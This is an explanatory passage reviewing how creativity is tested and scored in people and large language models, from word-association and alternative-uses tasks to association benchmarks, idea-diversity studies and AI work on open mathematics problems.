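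The Remote Associates Test tells the solver which words belong together, but in some word puzzles the solver has to work that out. In the connecting wall, a round of the British quiz show *Only Connect*, contestants sort 16 jumbled clues into four groups of four and then explain what links each group. They score points for both the groups and the explanations. Connections, a daily New York Times puzzle, uses a similar grid. The player submits four words at a time and loses after four mistakes.

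There are 2,627,625 ways to divide 16 words into four groups of four, but only one is correct. The difficulty comes mostly from red herrings, clues that also seem to fit another group. As a small example with two groups, take these eight words:

Earth, gold, iron, lead, mercury, Saturn, tin, Venus

Some word puzzles ask the solver to sort 16 words into four groups of four. In one example, five of the words are metals (mercury, gold, iron, tin and lead) and three others are planets. Mercury, gold, iron and tin would make a good group, but lead would then be left with the three planets, so mercury has to be the fourth planet. The solver therefore has to check what each group leaves for the others. One misplaced word always spoils two groups, so nobody can get exactly three of the four right.

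*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) introduced a dataset of 618 walls from 15 seasons of *Only Connect*. The researchers watched every episode to record how well contestants did at both grouping and explaining. This gives an unusually good human comparison, though the contestants were practised quiz players, not average people. The title refers to mental set, the same habit that misled models on altered riddles.

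*Missed Connections* (2024) found that GPT models could solve Connections puzzles with "moderate reliability" and did better when told to reason first. *Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) collected 438 games and compared several models with novice and expert players. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved only 18 per cent of the games completely. Novices did better and experts much better. *NYT-Connections* (2024) tested six models and found that GPT-4 fell nearly 30 per cent short of people.

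A language model has a larger vocabulary of words and phrases than almost any player, so gaps in vocabulary are unlikely to explain all of this. The puzzles assume an English-speaking, Western audience, but the models' training data contain plenty of text from that culture. The overlaps between groups are a more likely cause. A model that answers immediately tends to commit to the first plausible group, which may leave four words at the end that don't belong together.

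These scores are out of date, since they all come from models released before 2025. Today's reasoning models probably do much better because they tend to propose an answer, check it and start again. This suits the puzzle, since a solver can often tell that a group is wrong when the remaining words make no sense together.

Higher scores might also come partly from practice. *LLMs as Method Actors* (2024) suggests that developers may already be using Connections to guide their work on new models. Because a new puzzle comes out every day, researchers can guard against this by testing a model only on games published after its training data end.

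## How is divergent thinking turned into a number?

A test of divergent thinking has no single correct solution, unlike a Connections puzzle, so it can't be marked with an answer key. Psychologists have scored the answers by counting them, asking people to judge them, and measuring how far apart the words are in meaning. Language models now do well by most of these methods, partly because some of the methods reward things that are hard for people and easy for machines.

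### Scoring a list of uses

The most widely used test is the Alternative Uses Task, the formal name for Guilford's brick question. *A Network Model of Goals Boosts Convergent Creativity Performance* shows the usual way to score it. Participants had two minutes to think of creative uses for a brick. Three trained coders then judged every use separately, in random order, without knowing the study's hypothesis.

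Suppose someone writes "doorstop", "paperweight", "grind it into pigment" and "heat it, wrap it in a towel and warm a bed with it". The four usual scores are:

- Fluency is the number of uses, here four.
- Flexibility is the number of categories the uses fall into. The coders had a list of 27 categories, such as weapons, and had added eight of these themselves because the original 19 didn't fit every answer.
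- Originality is how unusual the uses are. Raters either judge this directly or give points for answers that few other people gave. "Doorstop" would earn little and "pigment" more.
- Elaboration is the amount of detail, which is greatest in the bed-warming idea.

Human raters score the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a standard set of open-ended tasks that the American psychologist E. Paul Torrance first published in 1966. The verbal tasks can include imagining the consequences of an improbable event, and the figural tasks completing an unfinished drawing.

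### Why longer lists look more original

Originality is hard to separate from fluency, the number of ideas a person lists. If one use in four is rare enough to earn a point, a person who lists four uses can expect one point and a person who lists twelve can expect three, although their ideas are equally good on average. The longer list still has an advantage if only each person's best idea counts. The chance of at least one rare idea is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent, for the shorter list and 1 − 0.75¹², or 97 per cent, for the longer one. Later ideas also tend to be less common than early ones, as Benedek and Neubauer found with word associations.

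Scorers can average the originality of all a person's ideas, but this penalises anyone who includes a few ordinary ones. They can instead score the same number of ideas from everyone, or use statistics to estimate how original people would be if their lists were equally long.

Fluency means very little for a model, because the prompt usually sets the length of the list. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), for example, asked models for 100 uses of each object, more than a person could write in two minutes.

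### From human raters to trained judges

Human raters are slow and don't always agree, so the first automatic scorers replaced them with semantic distance. A program turns the object and the proposed use into vectors and counts the use as more original the further it is from the object. For a brick, "pigment" scores higher than "wall" because it is further away. But distance doesn't measure whether a use makes sense, so "Tuesday" may score higher still, even though it isn't a use for a brick.

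Later scorers learn from human ratings. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) describes two of them. Ocsai is GPT-3 trained further on 27,217 answers to the Alternative Uses Task and the ratings people gave them. CLAUS, a smaller language model trained in the same way, has outperformed a scorer based on semantic distance. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) used both so that the results would not depend on the quirks of one scorer. Ocsai scores answers from 1 to 5, while CLAUS, which was trained on answers in 12 languages, scores them from 0 to 1.

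The length of an answer can distort its score, even when people do the scoring. The same paper notes that an answer's length and detail can affect earlier scoring methods, and *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024) found that human evaluators rated longer answers as less original. This matters when comparing models with people, because models often write more elaborate answers.

A trained judge also has the weakness that it learned to predict how people rate answers written by people. Its scores may not be accurate for a model's answers, which may differ in style. Judges can also agree with one another without being right. In a preliminary check by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, whose main study appears below, GPT-4 rated creative texts more consistently than human experts did.

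### Models on the Alternative Uses Task

An early study, *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022), compared GPT-3's answers with answers that people had given in previous research. Experts rated the answers for originality, usefulness and surprise, and the researchers also measured flexibility and semantic distance. People did better overall, but the researchers thought it "only a matter of time" before GPT-3 caught up.

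In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini compared three chatbots, including ChatGPT running GPT-4, with 256 people. The chatbots' answers were better on average, partly because people gave more poor ones, but the best human answers matched or beat theirs. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative than humans on divergent thinking tasks* (2024) reported that GPT-4 was more original and more elaborate than people on all three tasks, even after the researchers controlled for fluency, the number of answers given. Another study placed GPT-4 in the top 1 per cent of people for originality and fluency on the Torrance tests, although the fluency result is hard to interpret for a model.

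Comparisons of human and machine creativity don't all agree. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes the contradictions mostly to differences in method. It also argues that a single comparison between "humans" and "machines" is too simple, so it divides its human participants into a more creative and a less creative group.

### Ten words as different as possible

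The Divergent Association Task, published in 2021 by the psychologist Jay Olson and his colleagues, is scored without human raters. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, excluding names and technical terms. A program takes the first seven valid words, which leaves room for a misspelling or two, and measures the semantic distance between each of the 21 possible pairs.

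The distance comes from the cosine of the angle between two word vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is

score = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs

Three words make only three pairs. With invented cosines, "cat", "dog" and "volcano" might give:

| Pair | Cosine | Distance × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.80 | 20 |
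| cat, volcano | 0.10 | 90 |
| dog, volcano | 0.15 | 85 |

The score is the average of the three distances, (20 + 90 + 85) ÷ 3 = 65. Replacing "dog" with "justice", whose distances from the other two words are 95 and 94, raises the score to (90 + 95 + 94) ÷ 3 = 93. Real scores mostly fall between 50 and 100.

People's scores correlate with their performance on the Alternative Uses Task, compound remote associates and insight problems. These correlations are the main reason for treating a list of unrelated nouns as a sign of creative ability.

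### Why random words score well

People trying to think of unrelated words have to resist their own associations, such as following "cat" with "dog", or writing "lamp" and "chair" because both are in the room. A high score suggests that they succeeded. A program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary has no such associations to resist. If the dictionary's nouns were spread evenly over 1,000 topics, seven random ones would include two on the same topic only about 2 per cent of the time.

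In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) compared models with 500 lists of ten random nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words. No family of models beat the random lists at any setting. They used newer word vectors because GloVe, the usual choice, can exaggerate the distance between rare words. An earlier study also found that random words generally scored highest.

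They then asked the models to list words that would maximise their "Divergent Association Task (DAT) score", without explaining the scoring. Most model families scored higher than they had with the ordinary instructions. The models had evidently learned something about the test in training, which is a mild form of contamination.

The instructions affect models' scores, so these results don't mean that models choose their words at random. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked for a list of ten words without saying that the words should differ, every model scored lower than it did with the real instructions. But a test on which random words score so well can't show that a model has any creative ability. People's scores are easier to interpret because people are bad at choosing words at random.

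### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues proposed the Conditional Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that differ from one another but all relate to a cue word. For "ocean", a good list might include "whale", "salt", "cable" and "treaty". "Violin" differs from them all but has little to do with the ocean. Requiring the words to fit as well as differ brings the test closer to the standard definition of creativity.

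The task measures novelty and appropriateness. Novelty uses the same formula as before. Appropriateness is the average of 100 × (1 + cosine similarity) between the cue and each word, so it rises as the words get closer to the cue. A model is ranked only if its words are closer to the cues, on average, than random words are, by a margin that chance is very unlikely to explain. The ranking uses novelty alone.

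All the models passed when tested on 539 cues. Smaller, faster models generally scored higher than larger ones, whose words were closer to the cue and less varied. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "fragmentation", "diversity", "harmony", "whole", "difference", "separation", "aggregate", "coalition", "relationship" and "inclusion". Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions and behave safely may make their answers more predictable, but they have not tested this.

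The ranking depends heavily on how strict the relevance check is. A model whose words are only slightly more relevant than random ones can still come first if they are varied enough, so the score favours models that stay loosely on topic. A stricter check might reverse the order. The comparison with people is also limited because it uses only 99 lists from 11 people.

### The average person and the top tenth

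*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison on the original task. It used the scores of 100,000 English speakers, half of them women, with equal numbers from five age groups. According to the 2024 preprint, these people had heard about the test from news articles, social media or friends, so they were probably more interested in creativity than most.

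GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, and Google's GeminiPro scored about the same. GPT-4-turbo, a later version, scored lower than GPT-4. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues then added models released up to June 2025 and grouped the people by score. Several models beat the average of the whole sample, but none beat the average of the top half, let alone the top tenth.

This gap is real, but it sounds larger than it is, because the researchers picked the top half by the same score they then compared, which guarantees a high average. In a separate sample of 26,585 people, the average score was 80.86, with a standard deviation of 6.58. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top half would average about 86 and the top tenth about 92. A model that matched the top half's average would already outscore about 79 per cent of people. Some people in the top groups also scored high partly by luck,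 while each model's score is an average over 500 lists. It would be fairer to choose the creative people by a different test, as Benedek and Neubauer did in their study of associations.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the top of the range in *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, but found that models were no more creative than people even on average. Two of the researchers work at the University of Hong Kong, which reported in HKU Bulletin (2026) that a paper from the project had appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

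The other sample comes from *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether bigger models do better. The researchers ran 35 models, with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, 700 times each, and scored all ten words instead of seven. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 1.5 points, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Developers don't publish the size of many commercial models, but the pattern held when the researchers left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

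Zhuo and colleagues conclude that making models larger may not be enough to keep improving their divergent creativity. The test may be part of the reason, because a model whose words are already nearly all unrelated can hardly raise its score, whatever else it can do.

### Temperature and wording

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks words. The model divides each word's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If "elephant" scores one point more than "gravel", the model is 7.4 times as likely to pick "elephant" as "gravel" at a temperature of 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at 1.0, and 1.9 times as likely at 1.5.

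In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, raising the temperature to 1.5 gave GPT-4 an average score of 85.6, higher than 72 per cent of people, and made it repeat words less often. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that randomness raised the scores of other models, though it made them less stable, but did not raise GPT-4's. GPT-4 beat 96 per cent of people when it always chose the most likely word. Nakajima and colleagues saw no consistent effect across model families. Even a clear gain would be hard to interpret, because a higher temperature adds randomness and random words score well.

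Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher when told to vary the origins of their words and lower when told to use opposites. Opposites such as "light" and "darkness" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors are close together. On the Alternative Uses Task, *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* compared people with a "naive" and an "expert" AI agent. Both agents scored higher than people on originality and feasibility, and the expert agent beat the naive one only on originality.

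### Are the human tests used up?

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that the tests made for people no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. They tested two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini did much better on the Remote Associates Test, but the two models' scores for divergent thinking barely differed. For alternative uses, where 1 would mean very distant, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.81 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.80. For unrelated words, they scored 0.84 and 0.82.

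The check tested only two small models, which is weak evidence about the strongest ones, and it included no people. On the usual scale, a score of 84 is only about three points above the human average in Zhuo and colleagues' sample. Model scores have levelled off well below those of the best people, so "saturated" can't mean that models have reached the top of the human range.

One of the answers suggests that the scoring may be at fault. Asked for uses of a book, GPT-5-mini wrote "Reading; Doorstop; Paperweight; Coaster; Gift" and five more. The list scored 0.83, even though reading is the ordinary use of a book and paperweight is an unsurprising answer. A human rater would probably have scored it lower.

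### CREATE

Wadhwa and colleagues built a benchmark called CREATE to replace these tests for models. Each of its 931 questions asks for as many connections as possible between a named person, gene or drug and something else. One asks how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One path, or chain of connections, is that Vettel drove for Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, Piquet's partner. The researchers built each question from facts in Wikidata, a public database, so that at least one good path exists, but models can earn points for any others they find.

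Each path gets a quality score from 0 to 5, and a single false link makes the score 0. Otherwise, the path gets the score of its least exclusive link. A link that at most ten people or things could share scores 5, and one that thousands share scores 1. For example, being someone's stepson is a strong link because few people are, while having the same nationality is a weak one.

The total also depends on how different the paths are from one another:

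total = q₁ + γ × q₂ × d₂ + γ² × q₃ × d₃ + ...

Here q is a path's quality, and d is its distance from the most similar path already counted, from 0 for a near copy to 1 for a quite different path. γ, called "patience", is at most 1 and lowers the value of later paths, as if the reader were getting tired. At each step the program counts the remaining path that adds the most to the score.

Suppose a model finds two nearly identical paths of quality 4 that are 0.1 apart, and one of quality 3 at a distance of 0.8 from both. With a patience of 0.9, the total is 4 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 4 × 0.1, or about 6.5, of which the near copy adds only about 0.3.

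GPT-5.5 came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second, but the gap between them was too small to be statistically reliable. The table gives other results at a patience of 0.9.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Total | True paths per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Medium | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | High | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Extra high | 10.0 | 6.4 |
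| GPT-4.1 | None | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Medium | 5.3 | 2.8 |

GPT-5-mini found more than twice as many true paths as Gemini 3 Pro, but scored slightly lower because its paths were weaker and more alike. More reasoning helped GPT-5-mini a lot but did not help gpt-oss-120b. Gemini 3.1 Pro held back answers that might be false, and Claude Opus 4.7, which sets its own thinking time, seems to have stopped too soon. Their low scores may therefore reflect caution and limited effort more than a lack of ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less cautious, and nearly half of its paths contained a false link.

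Asking models again raised their scores, while telling them to "be creative" made almost no difference. GPT-4.1's score rose from 9.4 to 13.8 when the researchers showed the model its earlier answers and asked for different ones, and to 16.0 when they pooled several independent attempts. Both methods use much more computing, and extra paths raise the score.

The scoring uses a language model to check whether each link is true. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 346 links by hand and found that the model caught 94 per cent of the false ones. But nearly half of the links it marked false were true, often because they involved obscure people or facts. In one case, it rejected a link between two musicians because it had no record of one of them. This is a serious weakness because the test is meant to reward connections that few people would think of.

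Three different models acting as judges agreed more closely when the score was broken into parts than when they rated creativity directly (0.76 against 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). The totals also correlated at 0.55 with the overall creativity ratings that two of the researchers gave to 105 sets of answers.

CREATE has no human scores, so it doesn't measure whether models are better or worse than people at finding such connections. Most people would probably do badly on questions about genes and drugs because they don't know the facts. Missing knowledge also limits models to some extent, since a model can't link Vettel to Piquet without knowing who drove for Toro Rosso. CREATE therefore measures knowledge and the ability to search it together, and a higher score could come from an improvement in either or both.

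## Do creativity scores predict creative work?

In the Alternative Uses Task, people list uses for an object such as a brick. Psychologists use the task because they expect the scores to help predict inventions, stories and other creative work. The evidence for this is weak even in people, and until recently hardly anyone had checked it for models.

### What the scores predict in people

In people, scores on the alternative-uses test correlate weakly with self-reported creative achievement. Schapiro and colleagues cite two analyses that pool many studies, which found correlations of 0.22 (in 2008) and 0.17 (in 2024). If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 gives someone in the top half on the test about a 56 per cent chance of being in the top half for achievement, compared with 50 per cent if the test predicted nothing.

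The Divergent Association Task asks for ten unrelated nouns. Its scores correlate with alternative-uses scores at 0.32 to 0.51, and alternative-uses scores correlate with creative achievement at about 0.2. If the task were related to achievement only through alternative-uses scores, its correlation with achievement would be about 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08.

Creative achievement also depends on training, money and luck, which a ten-minute test can't measure, and people may report their own achievements inaccurately. The tests could therefore still be measuring something despite the low correlations, but a score is of very little use for predicting what a particular person will create.

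Better evidence that creativity scores predict creative work in people would not show that they do so for models. Psychologists use memory for strings of digits as one sign of intelligence in people, but any computer can store a million digits. Similarly, a short program by Schapiro and colleagues scored 94.1 on the Divergent Association Task, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. The program adds one word at a time, choosing words far in meaning from those already on its list.

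### Checking the tests against other work

To find out what the tests predict in models, Schapiro and colleagues compared the scores of 55 models from ten companies with the models' results on seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks measure creative writing, one using public votes, one using ratings by Claude Sonnet, and one using a panel of language models that check whether a story includes required elements and is well told. Two measure how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same request repeatedly. The last two cover combining unrelated things and proposing scientific ideas.

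For each test and benchmark, the table shows a plain correlation and one that controls for a model's score on the MMLU-Pro exam, as in the analysis of the Remote Associates Test. In PACE, a test from 2025, models write chains of 20 associated words, and the score measures how far the meaning shifts along each chain.

| Benchmark | Ten unrelated nouns | Unrelated nouns with a cue word | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
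| Writing, public votes | 0.49, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.71, 0.41 |
| Writing, rated by Claude | 0.76, 0.53 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.71, 0.30 |
| Writing, required elements | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.29, 0.39 | 0.76, 0.52 |
| Variety (Hivemind) | 0.30, −0.01 | 0.25, 0.31 | −0.05, 0.07 |
| Variety (NoveltyBench) | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.17 |
| Combining ideas | 0.69, 0.32 | −0.06, −0.26 | 0.70, 0.22 |
| Scientific ideas | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.05, −0.04 | 0.44, 0.28 |

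Only the Divergent Association Task had a statistically reliable link with all three writing benchmarks after the adjustment. This is surprising, because random words score well on the test. The researchers measured distance by averaging scores from three sets of word vectors. When they used GloVe alone, the usual choice for this test, only the link with the required-elements benchmark stayed reliable.

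Nakajima and colleagues' version with a cue word did not correlate reliably with any of the seven. The comparison for scientific ideas covered only 20 to 22 models, so it could have missed a correlation below about 0.56.

The benchmarks are also imperfect. The public's votes on writing correlate at 0.87 with the exam, so even a test that predicted those votes perfectly could correlate at most 0.49 with the part of the votes that the exam doesn't explain. The public or a language model may also prefer a story that an editor wouldn't publish. The study therefore gives some reason to use the Divergent Association Task as a rough guide to how well models will do on writing benchmarks, but little reason to use any of these tests as a general measure of a model's creativity.

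### Training models to associate

If creative writing and problem solving depend partly on making associations, then practising association should improve both. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with the board game Codenames in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*. In the game, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the board and away from the others. The clue "platform", for instance, might connect "chair", "altar" and "stage".

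The attraction of the game is that a computer can score it without judging creativity. The researchers rewarded a model according to the words its clue led another model to guess:

reward = (share of target words guessed) − (share of other words guessed) − (share of guesses not on the board)

If there are four target words and five others, and the partner guesses three targets and one other word, the reward is 3/4 − 1/5 − 0 = 0.55. The models also practised guessing from clues. Deshpande and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 3,680 such tasks, then tested them on ten kinds of creative task and four sets of reasoning problems. These are some of the results before and after training:

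| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of different words in 100 lists of unrelated nouns | 20% to 10% | 16% to 11% | 26% to 28% |
| Remote associates solved | 5.5% to 5.9% | 11.4% to 12.6% | 34.3% to 35.1% |
| Connections puzzles solved completely | 11.5% to 11.7% | 29.9% to 27.6% | 50.8% to 47.2% |
| Long stories, out of 100 | 31.4 to 31.7 | 39.3 to 39.6 | 48.2 to 48.8 |
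| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 43% to 57% | 67% to 70% | 80% to 67% |

The largest model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, but mostly by very little. It got worse at Connections, the task most like its training, apparently because it now reasoned for longer and lost track of the rules. It put the same word in two groups 17 times, up from seven. With its written reasoning switched off, it solved as many puzzles as before. The two smaller models mostly gained in reasoning, while the variety of their words fell sharply. On the mathematics set, the largest model's score fell from 80 to 67 per cent, a difference of only four problems out of 30.

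In a different experiment, *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) directly rewarded three open models for association. Language models graded each piece of text for the novelty, number, variety and detail of its associations, and the grades became the reward. Story scores rose by 9.8 to 13.4 per cent and chart-making scores by 8.7 to 10.2 per cent, while programming results ranged from a loss of 1.5 per cent to a gain of 8.3 per cent.

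The programming results are the most trustworthy because tests check whether the code works, while automated graders scored the stories and charts. A model trained to score well with one language model may simply have learned to produce work that other language models also rate highly. On a sample of stories, however, the graders' scores agreed fairly well with people's, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80.

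Neither study compared association training with the same amount of reward training on something unrelated. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that the general method, or the habit of reasoning first, could account for some of their gains. The evidence so far is that training on association carries over a little to other creative tasks, but it is unknown whether the association itself is the reason.

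### Whales and mattresses

The tests so far ask for words, or for links that already exist. A more demanding test is to make something new from two unrelated things. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, built a benchmark called Kombine that does this in three ways, using pairs drawn at random from well-known entries in Wikidata:

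- Association: connect the pair by a chain of true facts. Claude Opus 5 got from radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", which is about Van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*.
- Analogy: find relations the pair share, then carry something across. Claude Fable 5 noted that barnacles live on a whale's skin as dust mites live in a mattress's cover. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so it invented a drone that grooms whales.
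- Blending: find a description that fits both things and build a new concept that inherits from each. From Adam Smith and bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 made a "market colony", whose members coordinate through local signals and specialise by a division of labour.

The researchers gave the benchmark to 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and to 75 people recruited online. They counted an association as valid if every link was true, an analogy if its facts were true and its relations matched, and a blend if the shared description fitted both things.

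| Valid answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

Blending was hardest for both. Asked to blend photosynthesis and bread, Fable 5.1 described a porous carbohydrate whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true of bread but not of photosynthesis. When a model found a valid description, it built a coherent concept 97.1 per cent of the time, so the difficult step was the abstraction, as Hofstadter's account of analogy would predict. At least one model found a valid description for every pair, so no item was impossible.

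The gap between models and people is large, but it partly reflects differences in knowledge and effort. A chain from radio to the Milky Way requires knowing a particular song, and volunteers scored zero on items they skipped. Schapiro and colleagues note that working scientists or artists might do better. Language models also judged validity, and human judges agreed with the unanimous verdicts of a three-model panel only 75 per cent of the time.

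People also used everyday objects and feelings more often, linking them by movement or simple resemblance, while models named famous people and places and linked them by who wrote or studied what.

### Original once, repetitive many times

A model's answer can look original even when the model gives much the same answer to everyone who asks. GPT-5.4 had the highest average on the Divergent Association Task among the 55 models, but 39 of its 40 word lists contained "quasar". Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in all 40 of its lists, even with the temperature set very high.

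None of the tests in the table above reliably predicted variety on either benchmark. Schapiro and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to produce one unusual answer from the ability to produce many different ones. Hivemind measures how much a model's answers to the same real user request differ. Models with higher exam scores tended to give less varied answers on it (a correlation of −0.59).

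Part of the cause seems to be the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The researchers compared five models before and after this training. The average score on the Divergent Association Task rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97, out of a possible 400. The assistant versions would look more creative to someone who saw a single list, but probably not to someone who saw all 40.

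Different models also produce similar ideas. In the Kombine study, models invented 2,070 concepts by analogy or blending. About one in five shared at least two properties with a concept that another model invented from the same pair. From opera and documentary film, for instance, one model proposed a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera". Both used archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. Overlap was far more common among blends (37.3 per cent) than among analogies (2.6 per cent). Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as models from different companies.

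Some coincidence is inevitable when 35 models work on each pair, and "opera" and "documentary" already suggest a docu-opera. But the difference between companies suggests that shared training also contributes.

### Why the ideas converge

A company that asks a chatbot for product ideas may get the same ones as its competitors. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared 99 people with 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. Each person or session proposed ten fitness products, one at a time.

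Earlier studies had mostly measured variety by semantic distance, which is misleading here because people word the same idea in many ways, while a model words different ideas alike. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, but a model's "smart kettlebell" and "smart jump rope" had a similarity of 0.71. Deng and colleagues instead had a language model sort each idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which gave 9 × 9 × 10 = 810 possible combinations. The gap between people and GPT-4o was then only a third to a half as large as when measured by semantic distance, but it was still substantial, with the people's ideas covering 208 combinations and the model's 89.

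One reason Deng and colleagues give is that people know different things, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different places, while every session of a model starts from the same pooled knowledge. The sessions' first ideas were already much more alike than people's.

The other is fixation, the tendency of early ideas to limit later ones, which is related to the mental set that Luchins demonstrated with water jugs. Each new idea could add at most three new categories, one for each way of sorting. People added an average of 1.020 categories per idea and GPT-4o added 1.023, so GPT-4o showed no more fixation within a session than a person did. The difference in overall variety came from where the sessions began.

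AI models' first ideas may be becoming more alike. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered about 14.3 categories, GPT-4o's covered 8.7 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's covered 4.2. Deng and colleagues suspect that training for reliability narrows the range of first ideas, but they didn't test this.

### What prompting changes

Asking models to take on different characters gives them more varied starting points. Deng and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as one of 99 creative fitness entrepreneurs or one of 99 randomly chosen ordinary characters, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The entrepreneurs' ideas covered 164 combinations, while the ordinary characters' ideas covered 208, the same number as people's ideas. Famous innovators probably appear together in the training text, so they lead the model to similar ideas.

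Ordinary characters made fixation worse, because the model stayed within its character's concerns and added only 0.875 categories per idea. To counter this, the researchers asked the model to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then describe the ideas in full. They also gave people a version of this procedure. The comparison uses 83 people or sessions in each group:

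| | Usual procedure | Titles first, then revise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary characters | not reported for 83 | 240 |

The combination of ordinary characters and revision scored 22 per cent higher than people for variety of ideas. Revision didn't help people, perhaps because trying to avoid an idea keeps it in mind. The study measured only variety, so a set of 240 combinations could score well and still include many products that nobody would buy.

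Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of prompts in *IDEAFix*. They wrote 81 design tasks, from irrigation systems to political campaign messages, and 25 prompts. Many of the prompts were based on methods that designers use to escape familiar ideas. A few were written specifically for models, for example by asking a model to sort its ideas into categories and then come up with ideas outside them. Simple prompts made five models' answers more original, measured by distance from the answers to ordinary prompts, but the models' answers still resembled one another.

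Grok 4.1's ideas were the most spread out, but its text was also by far the hardest for a language model to predict, so some of the measured distance between its ideas may come from unusual wording.

Repetitive answers would matter most if many people relied on the same few models. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, which found that scientists who used AI tools produced more but that science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Those tools include much more than chatbots, so the finding doesn't show that repetitive answers caused the narrowing.

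### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as in the whale-grooming drone. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an established style or set of rules, as when a chess player discovers a strong new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think of things they could not have thought of before. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy and Einstein's relativity are standard examples.

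Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. Nearly all the tests described so far measure combination, and none can establish that an idea is new to everyone. Unsolved mathematical problems are better for testing this. If nobody has published a solution, a model can't have memorised one, and a proof is either correct or not, so no judge has to rate its originality.

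### The mathematics of 2026

AI models solved famous problems at an unprecedented rate in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) cites a Retraction Watch report that the company withdrew three of them and revised 14 more within a day. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

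Counting solved problems can mislead, since some lists contain problems that few people had tried. Thomas Bloom's website collects hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, before the recent wave. In some cases, somebody had rediscovered or checked a solution from years earlier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Q* (2026) how much discovery has sped up, and treats solving problems from existing lists as a crude measure.

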